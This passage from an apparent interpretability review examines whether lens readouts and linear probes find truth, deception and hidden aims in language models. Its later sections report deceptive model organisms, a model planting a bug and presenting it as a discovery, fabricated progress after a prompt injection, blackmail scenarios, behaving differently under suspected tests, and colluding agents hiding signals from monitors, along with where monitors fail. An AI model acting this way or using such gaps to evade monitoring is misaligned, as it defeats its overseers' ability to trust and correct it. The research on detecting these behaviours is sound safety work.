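The measure is also poorly suited to output contrasts. For example, a direction might give the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary random scores, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and also raise the scores of 1,000 plural verbs by 1 and lower those of 1,000 singular verbs by 1. Its κ would be about 0.02, less than the loop variable's. If the shifts were three times as large, κ would still be only about 1.1. Raising just five tokens by 25 instead would give a κ of about 18. A direction that cleanly separates singular from plural verbs can therefore look unrelated to tokens by this measure.

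### No token direction, or one that the lens misses?

For number, the definition of the J-space hides a token-based direction that certainly exists. Suppose each verb's token direction is a stem vector of length 1 plus a number vector p for the plural, or minus p for the singular. Let p have length 0.2, and let all these vectors be orthogonal. Then

j("run") − j("runs") = 2p,

so two tokens determine p exactly. But the J-space does not allow subtraction. The best approximation to p from a single plural verb captures less than 4 per cent of its squared length, because the stem is so much longer than p. With 25 plural verbs, the different stems partly average out, and the sum captures half. Number would then lie mostly outside the J-space even though its direction comes entirely from tokens.

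Tense is less clear. It also has an output contrast, so the tense probe's direction might be close to the average of differences such as j("walked") − j("walk"). Removing up to 25 token directions, which can be added but not subtracted, might not remove such a difference. One could compute the average difference over many verbs, remove it while the model continues a past-tense passage, and compare the effect with removing the probe's direction. If only removing the probe's direction had an effect, the model would represent tense in a form that the token pairs do not capture.

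Some of the model's components seem to detect properties of a text from words that show them rather than words that name them. Gurnee and colleagues describe an attention head that links words with British spelling to nearby mentions of Commonwealth countries. When they translated the head's weights into tokens, the part that determines which words it attends from matched "colour", "centre" and "neighbour". Similarly, features that help to translate words into French responded to "avec" and "dans", as well as to the concept being translated. The head may be responding to the current word rather than to a stored representation of the writer's dialect. Still, someone who searched the readout only for "British" or "French" could miss both the head and the features.

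A relative clause has no token pairs to subtract, and whether it favors a singular or plural verb depends on the nouns. It is therefore more plausible that this state has no token direction than that the lens missed one. Ravfogel and colleagues could still find a small subspace for it, and use it to change the verb form BERT predicted, because they started from sentences that differed in structure instead of from the vocabulary.

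## Do truthfulness and deception have token directions?

Truthfulness has no output contrast because none of the tokens "true", "false" and "lie" corresponds consistently to whether a statement is true. After "The earth is flat", a model that represents the statement as false should answer "no" to "Is that right?" and "yes" to "Is that a mistake?". A model that is lying should give the opposite answers, and will probably not write "lie" in either case.

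A direction that detects false statements about cities may fail on other topics. Even one that works on every topic may not resemble the direction for the word "true". There are therefore three separate questions: whether a usable direction exists, whether it is the same across settings, and whether it aligns with a word. The evidence differs a great deal from one question to the next.

### Pairs of prompts instead of pairs of tokens

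Nguyen and Leng replace token pairs with k pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts and take the difference Δᵢ between a model's activations on each pair. They define a concept as a unit vector in an abstract "canonical" space, and use a map Ψ to take activations into this space. Mapping each difference and normalizing it gives k unit vectors uᵢ = ΨΔᵢ/‖ΨΔᵢ‖.

They assume that these vectors scatter around the concept's direction m according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for points on a sphere. Its density is proportional to exp(κ m · u), where κ measures how tightly the points cluster. The log-likelihood of all k vectors is therefore κ m · (u₁ + … + uₖ) plus a term that does not depend on m. The unit vector that makes this largest points along the sum. Mapping it back with Ψ⁻¹ gives the estimate

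v ∝ Σᵢ Δᵢ / ‖ΨΔᵢ‖,

which they call SAND, for "sum of activation-based normalised differences". If Ψ is the identity, the formula divides by ordinary lengths. If Ψ = Cov(γ)^(1/2), it divides by token-based lengths.

Under this definition, every unit vector counts as a concept, so only the choice of prompts makes v a direction for truthfulness rather than, say, for longer answers.

Nguyen and Leng used SAND to compute a truthfulness direction from six questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They then used this direction to choose answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose false answers are meant to be tempting. Accuracy averaged 62.3 per cent across three LLaMA-2 chat models, compared with 60.7 per cent for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Two ways of asking the models directly averaged 32.3 and 47.2 per cent. SAND also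 beat PCA on five other question-answering benchmarks, by 0.1 to 9 percentage points. The gain over PCA on TruthfulQA is small, but the gain over direct questions is good evidence that the models' activations contained information about truth that their answers did not reflect.

Their steering tests covered only gender, capitalisation and the change from French to Spanish, which all have token pairs. They therefore used the truthfulness direction for reading but not for steering. In the steering tests, SAND directions moved the odds of "queen" and "King" as intended, while PCA directions moved them the wrong way. This result may be weak evidence of the PCA directions' quality, since PCA alone does not determine the sign of a direction.

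### Nearly the same direction under two rules for length

The two versions of SAND produced nearly the same truthfulness direction, especially from the middle layers on. Adding up the differences without dividing by any length also produced nearly the same direction. Nguyen and Leng suggest two reasons. The first is that a transformer's activations tend to lie in a narrow cone. The second is that the singular values of the centred unembedding matrix C are close together in the LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so C stretches most vectors by similar factors.

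SAND uses the token-based length only to weight the pairs, so the agreement is a weak test of the metric. The token-based version divides each difference Δᵢ by its token-based length ‖ΨΔᵢ‖ before adding them up, and the ordinary version divides by ‖Δᵢ‖ instead. If the ratio of these two lengths is the same for every pair, the results are parallel even if the two metrics disagree about angles. For example, in the six-token model used earlier to illustrate token-based lengths, the differences e₁ + e₃ and e₁ − e₃ have the same length as each other under both metrics, so both versions of SAND return the direction of e₁. But the angle between the two differences is 90 degrees under the ordinary dot product and about 11 degrees under the token-based metric, which gives e₃ very little weight.

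The choice of weights hardly mattered for these prompts and models, but this does not show that the token-based metric suits truthfulness or that truthfulness is related to particular tokens. Other models may behave differently, since Park and colleagues found that the two metrics gave very different results for Gemma-2B. Even for LLaMA-2, the narrow range of singular values excludes the highest and lowest 1 per cent, which include some of the directions that Cancedda calls dark.

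### True statements with unlikely endings

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an early truth-probing method that needs no labels. It turns yes-or-no questions into pairs of statements, exactly one of which is true, and looks for a direction that separates the two in a logically consistent way. The direction it finds may represent truth or some other property that always differs between the two statements.

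Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used very simple statements labeled true or false, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". True sentences about well-known facts are usually also likely text, so they had to rule out that a probe for truth was detecting likely text instead. Negated statements help distinguish the two, because the likely ending is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country. The correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish.

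Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better, at least in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations as true or false.

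Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement about a translation from Spanish to label. They took the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements about cities, and added it at the end of the new statement, mainly at the full stop. For false statements, this moved the model's average preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" 85 per cent of the way to its average for true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements moved the preference 97 per cent of the way back. Directions from logistic regression classified the same statements about as well but moved the preference only 33 and 52 per cent of the way.

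This is strong evidence for a usable direction, although one control did surprisingly well. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts moved the preference by 70 and 54 per cent. Truth and probability had a 0.95 correlation on the test statements, so the intervention could not separate them well. Negated statements would have made a better test.

It also matters where in the sentence the vector is read. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" end in different words, so a vector from the last word reflects which word it is as well as whether the statement is true. With a full stop added, both sentences end in the same token, and any difference between their vectors there must come from the model's computation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found in six small models that without the full stop, the direction could separate true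 from false statements slightly better than chance at the input vectors, before the model had computed anything. Some of what looks like a truth direction can therefore be a difference between two answer tokens.

### "Is" and "is not"

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that an early truth classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They model the vector of a statement on a given topic as

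a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

The difference between true and false is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The dot product of these two vectors is

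4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and a direction taken from affirmative statements will tend to rank negated ones backwards. Vicidomini found this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, measuring separation by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is chance). A direction from affirmative statements reached 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the two differences was −0.415, so if the differences were equally long, t_P was about one and a half times as long as t_G.

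In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated affirmative and negated statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found no third direction of comparable importance when they added statements with "and" or "or" and statements in German. They found a similar plane in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. After they removed this plane, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Models therefore also have directions that correlate with truth only within one topic.

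What t_P represents is unclear. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may have a feature for close association, such as the one between Beijing and China. The association is present in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false, so the feature would behave just like t_P. If so, a probe trained on affirmative statements partly detects whether the names in a statement are closely associated.

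### One truth direction or several?

Single directions do worse when the facts are mixed. On 45 pairs of statements about common facts, Vicidomini's direction scored 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a logistic regression probe. On a mixture of two datasets, the direction scored 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the facts are varied or unfamiliar to the model.

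This does not quite follow, because a logistic regression probe also uses a single direction, its weight vector. Vicidomini's direction is the one along which the differences between true and false statements vary most, and the comparison shows that it is not the best direction for classification. A single weighted sum can detect a property well even if the model represents that property along several directions. Directions computed separately for different categories of fact are better evidence that there are several. These directions were not all the same, but the pattern of angles between them was similar across 14 models.

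The directions for truth and falsehood may not be opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate "is true" and "is false" directions for 16 models. Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1, but the cosine was higher for every probe, and the probe that generalised better gave directions that were less opposed. The two directions might share a component, such as one for whether a text makes a factual claim at all. If so, subtracting the token vector for "false" from the one for "true" would remove that component.

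*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares truth directions by their cosine and by whether a probe trained on one task works on another. Transfer is the safer guide because, unlike the cosine, it does not depend on an inner product. Changing the inner product can reduce the angle between two directions from 90 degrees to 11, as in the six-token model. A low cosine between two truth directions is therefore weak evidence that they represent different concepts.

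### Detecting lies or detecting instructions

A probe for truth does not necessarily detect deception, because people can say false things by mistake and mislead with true statements. Bürger and colleagues tested their truth classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, on role-play scenarios. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B plays an estate agent who knows that a house has termites. When a buyer asks about insects, the agent denies knowing of any problem, in almost the same words as an honest agent selling a house without termites. The classifier was right about 94 per cent of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression and 73 per cent for contrast-consistent search.

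The example illustrates why the answer's tokens are not enough, since the honest and dishonest replies hardly differ. But the test covered only 26 scenarios, each in two versions, and left out replies that the first author judged ambiguous.

Most deception probes instead learn from models that researchers have told to lie. *Rift* (2026) trained one on lies about geography in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, all the lies came from one prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect that template.

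Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence for this worry. It cites an AUROC of 0.999 for a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) and reports similar values for Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. But 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, because the model failed to lie or ignored the instruction. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probes separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as they separated real lies. The probes therefore detected something about being told to lie, which could be an intention or only the prompt.

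Kumar compared three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. The table gives the AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
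| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe is almost perfect on its own dataset and mostly useless or worse on the others. Using a different layer did not help. Kumar concludes that the types of deception occupy separate regions in the larger models. However, an unrelated direction should score about 0.5, whereas a probe that scores 0.15 would score 0.85 if reversed. The low scores suggest that instructed lies and contradicted beliefs share a feature that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other, much like t_P in affirmative and negated statements. This feature could reflect style or prompt format.

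Probes on the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than chance when the model answered in styles such as that of a pirate or a poet. Probes trained on four of the eight styles averaged 0.983 on the other four, so the failure came from narrow training data, and a direction that is robust to style exists for this kind of deception.

Kumar also rejects a single deception direction, because the first principal component of the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument has the same flaw as Vicidomini's comparison, since the near-perfect probes are single directions too. The failures to transfer are a better reason for doubt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a single improved probe for all types of deception raised the area under the curve by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108. The researchers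 chose these probes after seeing the results, which inflates the larger figure, but tests on synthetic data suggested that the same gain is possible if the type is known beforehand. The choice of instructions used to train the probe explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

Steering experiments show that deception directions can also change behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares directions from models that were told to deceive with directions from models that did so unprompted. On prompts that tested for fabrication, steering with an instructed direction raised a judge's average deception score from 6.2 to 84.8, while a spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9 at the same setting. Random directions left it between 3.9 and 7.3. The difference between the two effects suggests that a direction from instructed deception may not capture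 deception that the model chooses itself.

### Near-perfect scores and false alarms

An AUROC summarises a probe's performance over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest answers catches half of the deceptive ones at an AUROC of 0.95 and about 96 per cent at 0.998.

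Deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, the better of these probes raises about ten false alarms for every lie it catches, and the other about twenty. These figures are only illustrative because they assume that scores follow bell curves. Real scores may not, and the results depend most on the far tail of the scores for honest answers. Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate would be more useful for judging a monitor than another AUROC close to one.

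### Which words does the truth direction favour?

One could test whether a truth direction aligns with a word by comparing it, at the same layer, with j("true") − j("false") and with the corresponding differences for unrelated word pairs. The available evidence is less direct than this test.

Models have directions for writing verdicts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) multiplied the output directions of model components by the unembedding matrix and looked for words about truth among the tokens that each component promoted or suppressed most. One neuron promoted "true", "yes" and "TRUE" and suppressed "false" and "False". A Qwen model had 6,310 components that encoded the verdict in a true-or-false task, and many of them paired English words with their Chinese counterparts. But the paper selected components for their connection to these words and used a task that required a verdict. A model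 can use such components to write its answer while representing the truth of the statement in another direction at an earlier position.

Marks and Tegmark found signs of such a division. The logit lens gave tokens like "true" and "TRUE" just before the answer, but the researchers took their truth directions from the end of the statement, using statements without any request for a verdict. Adding such a direction at the end of a statement made "TRUE" more likely a few tokens later. The Jacobian lens includes effects on later tokens, so the direction may well have some alignment with "true". However, this effect occurred in prompts that required "TRUE" or "FALSE" as the answer, which few ordinary passages do. Effects on "yes" and "no" can also cancel in the lens's average, because a true statement makes "yes" the right answer to some questions and "no" the right answer to others.

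A truth direction might not favour any word. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer model that reads one fact, which may be false, and then predicts the attribute in a second fact. If the first fact is true, some components of the internal vector cancel, which shortens the vector. The rescaling before the output then enlarges the remaining components, which makes the model more confident in its prediction, though the prediction itself depends on the second fact. This mechanism resembles the confidence neurons in GPT-2 and could explain why a direction strongly affects predictions without having a token.

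The toy model shows only that such a mechanism is possible. Kumar tested whether deception probes in Gemma 3 simply measure uncertainty, which was estimated from how evenly the logit lens spread probability over the vocabulary. This estimate's correlation with the probes' scores was at most 0.454, and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. These probes therefore used something besides uncertainty.

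*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) suggests that a direction unrelated to any token would be of little use for steering. Across 24 concepts, steering worked best where the logit lens already gave the right answers, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A trained linear probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers did nothing. But the experiments measured success by the probability of one particular next token, so a close connection with that token's direction is unsurprising. The concepts also did not include truth, and Marks and Tegmark could change a verdict by editing vectors several tokens before it.

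*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared a linear probe's direction with the directions of answer tokens. It examined Minerva-7B's errors for signs that the model had the correct answer internally. Within the same range of layers, the Jacobian lens found the correct token in 25 of 29 cases, while the probe detected its presence in 14. In 25 cases where the model had suppressed the correct answer, removing the direction of the false answer's token restored the correct one in 11, while removing the probe's direction restored it in none.

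The token directions were clearly more useful here, but the comparison favours them. Removing a wrong answer's direction directly lowers that answer's score, whereas removing a signal that the correct answer is present should not make the model more likely to choose it. Adding the probe's direction would have been a fairer test. The tokens were also specific answers, so the result does not show that the directions for "true" or "lie" would have been useful.

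The same is true when a model lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the logit lens to the fixed tokens between a user's question and the model's reply. When the model was told to lie, the lens showed possible false answers, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", in the middle and late layers before the model began to write. These tokens gave the content of the lie, but a reader would have to know the correct answer to recognise them as false.

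## What can token-based searches for safety-relevant features find and miss?

To test whether a search method can uncover a hidden aim, researchers train a model to have one. Models given a known flaw in this way are called model organisms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to two of them.

Another team had trained one of these models on the idea that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model caters to these biases and conceals this. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the start of the model's responses to three kinds of prompt: requests that touched on a bias ("Give me a recipe for banana bread"), questions about the model itself, and unrelated questions ("What is 17 times 23?"). "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared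 among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds. Neither word appeared for any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens also failed to show either word in the model trained on the biases.

The words "reward" and "bias" would give an auditor a reason to look closer, but the auditor could not tell the model's aim from them, because they could also come from a model that tries to avoid such biases. The researchers counted these words because they knew what the model was hiding, whereas an auditor would have to pick them out from ordinary tokens such as "assistant" and "bot". Comparing the readout with the baseline model's would help, but a suitable baseline is not always available.

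The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and then misbehaved in ways nobody had directly trained. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the readout's top ten on 40 ordinary coding prompts. On one prompt, a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers, they made the response begin with "I". At that token, the baseline's readout contained words like "code" and "request", while the cheating model's contained many words for deception. The signal was weaker in text the model wrote freely, and absent on prompts unrelated to coding.

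The same words already appeared earlier in training, after the model had read invented documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating. Practice strengthened the signal and later safety training weakened it. The readout may therefore partly reflect what the documents were about, and it does not measure how likely the model is to cheat. A useful control would be a model that had read similar documents and then learned to report cheating.

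In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. They found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. The lens's success with the coding model may therefore not carry over to aims that a model acquires in other ways.

### Secrets that are words

A secret is easiest for a token-based search to find when it is itself a token. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studies models that give hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The secret word often has a high probability under the logit lens in the middle and late layers. The search averages each token's probability over the response at one layer and excludes words the model has written. A single sparse autoencoder feature also responded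 strongly to "smile".

An auditor may need to know what to look for, even when the secret is simple. One model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) conceals the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller model, receives some information about the secret beforehand so that it can make a reasonable guess.

Tokens can also reveal a broader disposition. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose the safer of two options without labelling which one was safer. When they restricted the training to one layer, its effect was close to that of adding a fixed steering vector. This vector's top ten tokens under the logit lens included "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with "clarinet". Many of the vectors for risky behaviour were also readable.

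### What does "fake" mean?

"Fake" appears in several of the Claude audits, with a different meaning each time. In the email scenario, where an AI system due to be wiped learns of an executive's affair, "fake" and "fictional" appear early in the prompt, apparently because the scenario looks artificial. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 can't find a bug in a program, so it decides to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appears at the comma where Claude changes its plan, and "fake" appears at the verb "add".

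A third meaning came from a prompt injection. Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Inside these results, the top tokens included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". In its reply, the model left out the results and described invented research progress instead.

A filter for "fake" would flag a model whether it suspects a test, detects an attack or commits fraud. An auditor needs something closer to a whole statement, such as "I am presenting a bug that I planted". The lens gives only a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a list does not show how the concepts relate to each other. So even when a concept has a single-token name, finding it can leave an auditor without the information they need.

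The injection example is also one of the few audits where the relevant concept has no single-token name. The word "injection" happens to be specific enough to suggest the whole phrase, whereas the fragment "black" is a poor clue to blackmail.

### Suspected tests

A safety test is less informative if a model recognises it and behaves better than usual. The model's output is a poor guide to whether this has happened. In a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

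Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of 28 tokens from Sonnet 4.5 in the email scenario to test whether the words in the readout affect behaviour. The tokens included "fake", "fictional" and fragments such as "hypoth", presumably from words like "hypothetical". Reasoning that described the situation as a test fell from 71 per cent of runs to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

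The drop from 71 to 3 per cent is partly an effect of the method, because removing the direction for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write "fictional". The rise in blackmail is better evidence, since none of the removed tokens describes blackmail. The model therefore behaved well partly because it suspected a test, but this was hardly the main reason, as it still declined to blackmail in 93 per cent of runs.

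Gurnee and colleagues also computed a score from the readout by taking the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" under the lens and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with the output of natural-language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced these autoencoders, which describe activations in writing. In 198 of about 94,000 readings from audits of Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test without saying so. The lens score separated these 198 from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

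This is not accurate enough to monitor for something so rare. On the same bell-curve assumption as for the deception probes, a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of the other readings would catch about 40 of the 198, along with some 940 false alarms. (Some of the 940 could be real cases that the autoencoder missed.)

The score did change in the expected direction in other tests. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on average in all eleven test suites, and clearly in eight. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. "Fictional" also tends to rank highly when Claude plays a character, even outside a test, so a high score can have a cause other than testing.

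### A model that marks its suspicions

Audits of production models have no independent record of what a model recognised. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created such a record by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign "§" to its answer whenever it recognises a test. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that do this, then trained it not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning.

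They then tried to predict the "§" sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They compared ten linear probes, 22 scores from the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an inserted activation. They built all of these on the original model so that none could learn what "§" meant. None consistently did better than chance.

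"Evaluation" and "test" are common words, so a missing name cannot explain this failure. The probes failed too, which means the problem is not specific to token directions. The methods may have lost accuracy because the additional training changed the model's internal vectors. The lens scores also counted only words about evaluation and deployment, plus control words. Even if "§" had risen in the readout, an auditor who did not know about the sign would have had no reason to count it.

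The "§" sign is also an imperfect indicator of whether the model takes a situation to be a test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used "§" in 94.3 per cent of answers when told it was being evaluated, compared with 5.0 per cent otherwise. In scenarios where a model acts as an agent and may turn against its employer, the same statement raised the rate only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, so the absence of "§" there does not show that the model took the situation to be real.

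Without being told, the model used the sign mainly for exam-like questions, including 99.7 per cent of those in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Recognising an exam question may differ internally from suspecting that an email about an affair is made up. So although Donnelly and colleagues give good evidence that these tools are unreliable in general, their result does not contradict the blackmail experiment.

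### Removing the words for honesty

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a principle affects a model's behavior through the words for it. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to reply with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The training targeted only these reflections, and the later tests didn't ask for any.

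In the fabrication test, the model had to summarise its progress after an agent planted a bug in the code and treated it as a discovery. The deception test gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. A grader scored each answer from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the readout before the model answered. The researchers then removed the directions of 176 such tokens for the fabrication test and 63 for the deception test, in both the original and trained models.

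| Average dishonesty score | Fabrication | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing the directions undid most of the training's gain on fabrication. Removing them from the original model left its score unchanged, which suggests that the removal did no general damage. This is strong evidence that the training worked largely through these directions. Honesty has no output contrast, but here a collection of related words captured most of its effect.

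Removing the directions left about three quarters of the trained model's reduction in deception. With the directions removed from both models, the trained model scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower before. The trained model's own score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which is more than half of the original gap, but the removal also made the original model more deceptive. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining benefit depends on words missing from their list or on changes that the lens does not capture. In the second case, a search for ethical words would miss most of what made the model more honest in these role plays.

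### What might leave no word

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as a low-compute way to flag transcripts for review, but "do not feel comfortable" claiming it is sufficient for monitoring. One reason is that a plan may not show up clearly if its central concept has no single-token name. Another is that practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, as when Claude continued a Spanish text without relying on the direction for "Spanish".

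Nobody has yet shown such a bypass for a harmful behaviour. In the cheating model, practice made the words for deception more prominent, which is some evidence against the worry. But much longer training could have a different effect, and models practise counting characters and continuing in Spanish throughout training.

The steering vectors of Wang, Engels and colleagues provide some evidence on concepts without names. They trained Gemma to predict the outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and to work out the distances and directions between an unnamed city and other cities. In both cases, adding a vector let the model answer new questions about the function or city, but the logit lens gave no readable tokens for the vector.

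The missing token for "3x + 2" may not explain why its vector was unreadable, because the vectors for cities were unreadable too, although "Tokyo" is an ordinary word. The best layer also differed, from 2 for the function to 15 for Tokyo and 22 for safe behaviour, and the logit lens is generally less reliable in earlier layers. Repeated training runs for the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity, so there may be no single direction to name. The experiment does show that a vector can change a model's behaviour without a readable list of tokens.

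Billa found a large gap between what the logit lens and a trained network could recover, even for single-token answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens recovered at most 28 per cent of answers to questions such as which country Paris is the capital of. A small network trained to correct the internal vectors before the unembedding recovered all the answers. The network could have inferred some of them from other information about the capital, so the gap may overstate what the lens missed. But the lens works only when the answer is already in a form that matches the unembedding vectors, so it can miss a concept even if a single token names it.

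### Searching without a list of words

A state can also appear under a word that nobody would think to search for. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude questions with no generally accepted answer and made it begin its response with an option it had previously rejected. "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the readout, although Claude went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent in the base model. A search for "objection" or "failure to comply" might have missed both words.

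A search can avoid relying on the list by comparing readouts. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) uses this idea to detect collusion among copies of the same model. In its scenarios, four agents work together, and two of them may have private instructions to work against the group. Before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readouts, compared with 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. The difference is large, but a monitor that relied on these words would often flag honest agents.

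Their method, J-PACT, does not use any such words. It splits each agent's activation into a few token directions, then calculates what share each token has. For a token with shares zᵢ and zⱼ in agents i and j, the pair's score is

gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢ zⱼ).

The method takes a pair's score for a token and subtracts the average score between either member and the agents outside the pair, setting negative results to zero. If two agents have shares of 0.09 and 0.04 for a token that the others lack, the pair scores 0.06. If all four agents have a share of 0.06, every pair scores zero, because no pair shares the token more than any other. J-PACT averages the results over the tokens that the pair shares, and treats the highest-scoring pair as the most suspicious.

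The table compares it with a list of words about collusion and with probes trained on labelled examples. The values are AUROCs averaged over four models with 20 to 284 billion parameters.

| | Main scenarios | New scenarios with different roles | Signals hidden in card-table talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| List of words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

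On the main scenarios, J-PACT performed much closer to the probes than the word list did, without labels or any prior idea of what the agents would share. It uses tokens only as coordinates for comparing agents, so a concept spread over twenty unrelated tokens could still contribute to the comparison. But the method assumes that honest agents all have the same role. In scenarios where their roles differed, such as a developer and three reviewers, honest pairs also shared concepts that the other agents lacked, and J-PACT did little better than chance. Those scenarios also had only one reading per agent, compared with three in the main ones.

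As with Kumar's deception probes, the signal may come partly from the private instructions. Both colluders had just read about the same scheme, so they would have words in common even if they then ignored it. An intervention on the card game gives better evidence that agents use such content. One player hid the card count ("negative", "neutral" or "hot") in casual remarks, and the other had to decode it. Swapping the directions for "hot" and "negative" at every position except the one that produced the answer made the receiver read 57 per cent of negative hands as hot, up from 2 per cent. Swapping random tokens had no such effect. However, the secret was one of three words, so the result does not show that a swap would work for a concept without a name.

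### What other searches need

The alternatives avoid some of these problems at the price of others.

| Search | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a lens readout | Words worth looking for | The concept appears under other words, or none |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | It detects something that only accompanies the label |
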